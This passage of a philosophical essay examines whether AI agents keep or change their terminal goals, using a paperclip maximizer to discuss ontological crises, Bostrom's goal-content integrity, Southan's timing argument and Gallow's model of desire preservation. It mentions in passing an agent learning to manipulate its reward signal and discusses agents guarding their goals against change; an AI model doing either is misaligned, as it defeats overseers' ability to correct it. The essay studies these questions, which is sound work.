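Clippy could face the same problem in ordinary physics. Its utility function depends partly on how long each paperclip lasts. In relativity, the time that passes between two events depends on how a clock moves between them. Suppose a paperclip rusts away after 100 years by a clock that travels with it. If Clippy sends it off at about 87 per cent of the speed of light, 200 years will pass at the factory before it rusts away. Before Clippy knew about relativity, it had no reason to distinguish these two ways of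 counting. Now it has a reason to launch its paperclips into space at enormous speed if factory time counts, though doing so wastes fuel if the paperclip's own time counts.

Clippy hasn't studied any other mind or questioned whether paperclips are worth having. It also can't choose between the clocks by comparing how much utility each choice leads to, because each clock defines utility differently. The proof that some self-modifying agents keep their goals doesn't cover this case, because those agents judge every change by an original utility function that already applies to whatever might happen.

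The two clocks agree almost perfectly at the speed of a delivery truck, so an agent that wanted a few boxes of paperclips on a shelf would never have to choose between the two definitions. A maximizer is more likely to have to choose, because it searches for the highest-scoring plan, and that plan may well be one on which the definitions disagree.

In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that changes how it represents its goal in order to carry the goal over into a new ontology. That description is fair when one translation is clearly best, but when several are equally good, nothing makes one of them the old goal and the others new goals.

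De Blanc suggests that programmers could prepare for the problem by describing a family of possible models and translating the utility function into all of them before switching the machine on. This would work if the true model belonged to the family, but nobody in 1850 could have included quantum physics. Programmers could instead define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands in for the changes people want, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

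People have ontological crises too. A woman who lights a candle every year for her dead mother's soul may come to believe there are no souls. She might stop, or keep lighting the candle in her mother's memory, and she could regard either choice as faithful to what she had cared about.

Bugmaster was therefore right that research can unsettle an agent's terminal goal, even when the research isn't about the agent. But he expected Clippy to lose interest in paperclips, whereas de Blanc's agent tries to stay as close to its old goal as its new model allows.

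### Changing a goal in order to achieve it

An agent could guard against some of these dangers if it wanted to keep its goals. Bostrom thinks most agents would want to, since an agent is usually more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps it. He calls this goal-content integrity and lists it among the convergent instrumental goals. But he also describes several cases in which an agent may deliberately change its terminal goals.

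An agent sometimes has reason to change its terminal goals because other agents can see what it wants. Suppose a steelmaker would deliver steel to Clippy on credit if it trusted Clippy to pay, but knows that Clippy won't pay if keeping the money yields more paperclips. Clippy could make honouring its agreements a terminal goal and let the steelmaker inspect its program. It would then get the steel and make more paperclips, even after paying. Other agents may also prefer that an agent have certain goals, and it may change its goals to please or spite them.

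An agent may also have terminal goals about its own goals. For example, an agent that wants to be compassionate may welcome a change to its goals that would make it compassionate.

The last case is the storage a utility function takes up. Suppose Clippy's utility function includes a special rule for paperclips in conditions it has a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting, where the rule would save 100 tonnes of paperclips. On average, the rule saves a tenth of a gram. If storing it uses up a gram of steel, Clippy should delete it.

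In a footnote, Bostrom adds a more exotic possibility involving evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, including news about what other agents will do. An agent that follows this theory might become altruistic towards distant agents like itself, because doing so would be evidence that they will do the same for it. Bostrom points out that the agent could get the same result by always acting as if it had the altruistic goal.

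In most of these cases the change serves the agent's old goal, as it would if the Pebblesorters gave Clippy paperclips in exchange for loving pebbles. Clippy can therefore learn something about other agents that gives it a reason to change its terminal goals, even though it never doubts that paperclips are worth having. But after the change it no longer chooses by paperclips alone, so it may make further changes that its earlier self would have rejected.

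Human cases are harder to classify. People who decide to have a child may expect to love the child for its own sake, although they don't feel that love yet and may not even like children. Perhaps they already want to become people who love someone in this way, or want the experience of being parents, which necessarily includes that love. People also let their values drift, and Bostrom thinks this may often be because they don't know precisely what their values are. If so, some apparent changes in people's values may be changes in what they believe their values are.

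### The timing problem

Bostrom's exceptions don't undermine his main argument, since they only show that an agent sometimes serves its goals best by changing them. Southan and colleagues do object to the main argument. They argue that while an agent has a goal, it can do everything the goal requires at that time, and once it drops the goal, it no longer has that goal. They conclude that the agent never fails to take the means necessary to a goal it has, so it is at no point instrumentally irrational.

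The idea is easier to follow if instrumental rationality is a requirement that can be met in two ways. *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason* describes it as a requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Someone who intends to catch the early train but refuses to get up at six violates it. She can meet it by deciding to get up at six or by dropping her plan to catch the train.

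One critic adapted an example of Southan's in the LessWrong discussion. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all of the first day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up no longer wanting to finish. On Southan's view, she was not instrumentally irrational on either day.

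The critic replied that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and could see that she had to keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues, who had anticipated this objection, accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of means it will need later. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent will then never fail at a goal it still has. The critic answered that an agent is instrumentally irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, whether or not it fails at that goal, and that Marian didn't take them while she still had the goal.

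Goals about what happens after one's death support the critic. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to inherit her house, knows that this requires a will, and never signs one. The failure comes only after her death, when she presumably has no goals. So she never fails at a goal while she has it, yet she was plainly irrational not to sign. Southan and colleagues could say that their exception doesn't cover her, because the means she failed to take was signing a will. But their reason for the exception applies to her just as well.

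Another reply concerns which goal an agent uses to judge the future. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. A critic argued that she fails once by Monday's goal, whereas she would not have failed if she had kept it. Southan answered that she "fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'" The critic took this to mean that Ronya was not using her current goal to evaluate the future. Southan suggested that she might be using it but still consider its failure irrelevant once she no longer had it.

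Clippy can't see it this way, because it counts the paperclips that a changed self would fail to make. Other participants said that only an extremely short-sighted agent would be indifferent, and that planning even two steps ahead would usually give it a reason to keep its goal. They found exceptions, such as a maximizer that has run out of steel and can't plan how to get more. It could change its goal while idle, since nothing it could do would make any paperclips. Southan replied that his argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness.

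The remaining disagreement is about what a goal is. Southan takes a goal to be an end that an agent intends to bring about. One critic thought this left out desire. He said that if he told his boss he had the goal of finishing a report but no desire to finish it, this would be closer to a lie than to a goal. A system that wants something has mechanisms that favour whatever it expects to bring that thing about, and those mechanisms will also work against a decision to stop wanting it. Southan accepted that this was the point he most needed to develop.

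He claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to drop its goals. He agrees that keeping a goal is usually rational and usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He doesn't predict that machines will drop their goals, and he allows that there may be other reasons to expect them not to. If he is right, people can't infer that an agent will guard its goals merely from its skill at finding means to them.

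An agent may tend to keep its goals even if rationality doesn't require it to. Gallow models an agent, Sia, whose desires are random, and finds that instrumental rationality biases her towards preserving them. Suppose Sia must either keep her desires or replace them, and will then choose one of three worlds. If she keeps them, she will choose the world she now likes best; if she replaces them, she is equally likely to choose any of the three. Each world's description includes whether she kept her desires, so there are six possible worlds, and how much she now likes each is drawn at random from the same bell curve. She prefers to keep her desires if she likes the best of the three worlds in which she keeps them more than she likes the other three on average, which happens about 81 per cent of the time.

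In this example Sia knows which act will replace her desires, but an agent that opens a book on ethics or adopts a new theory of physics may not know whether doing so will replace its own.
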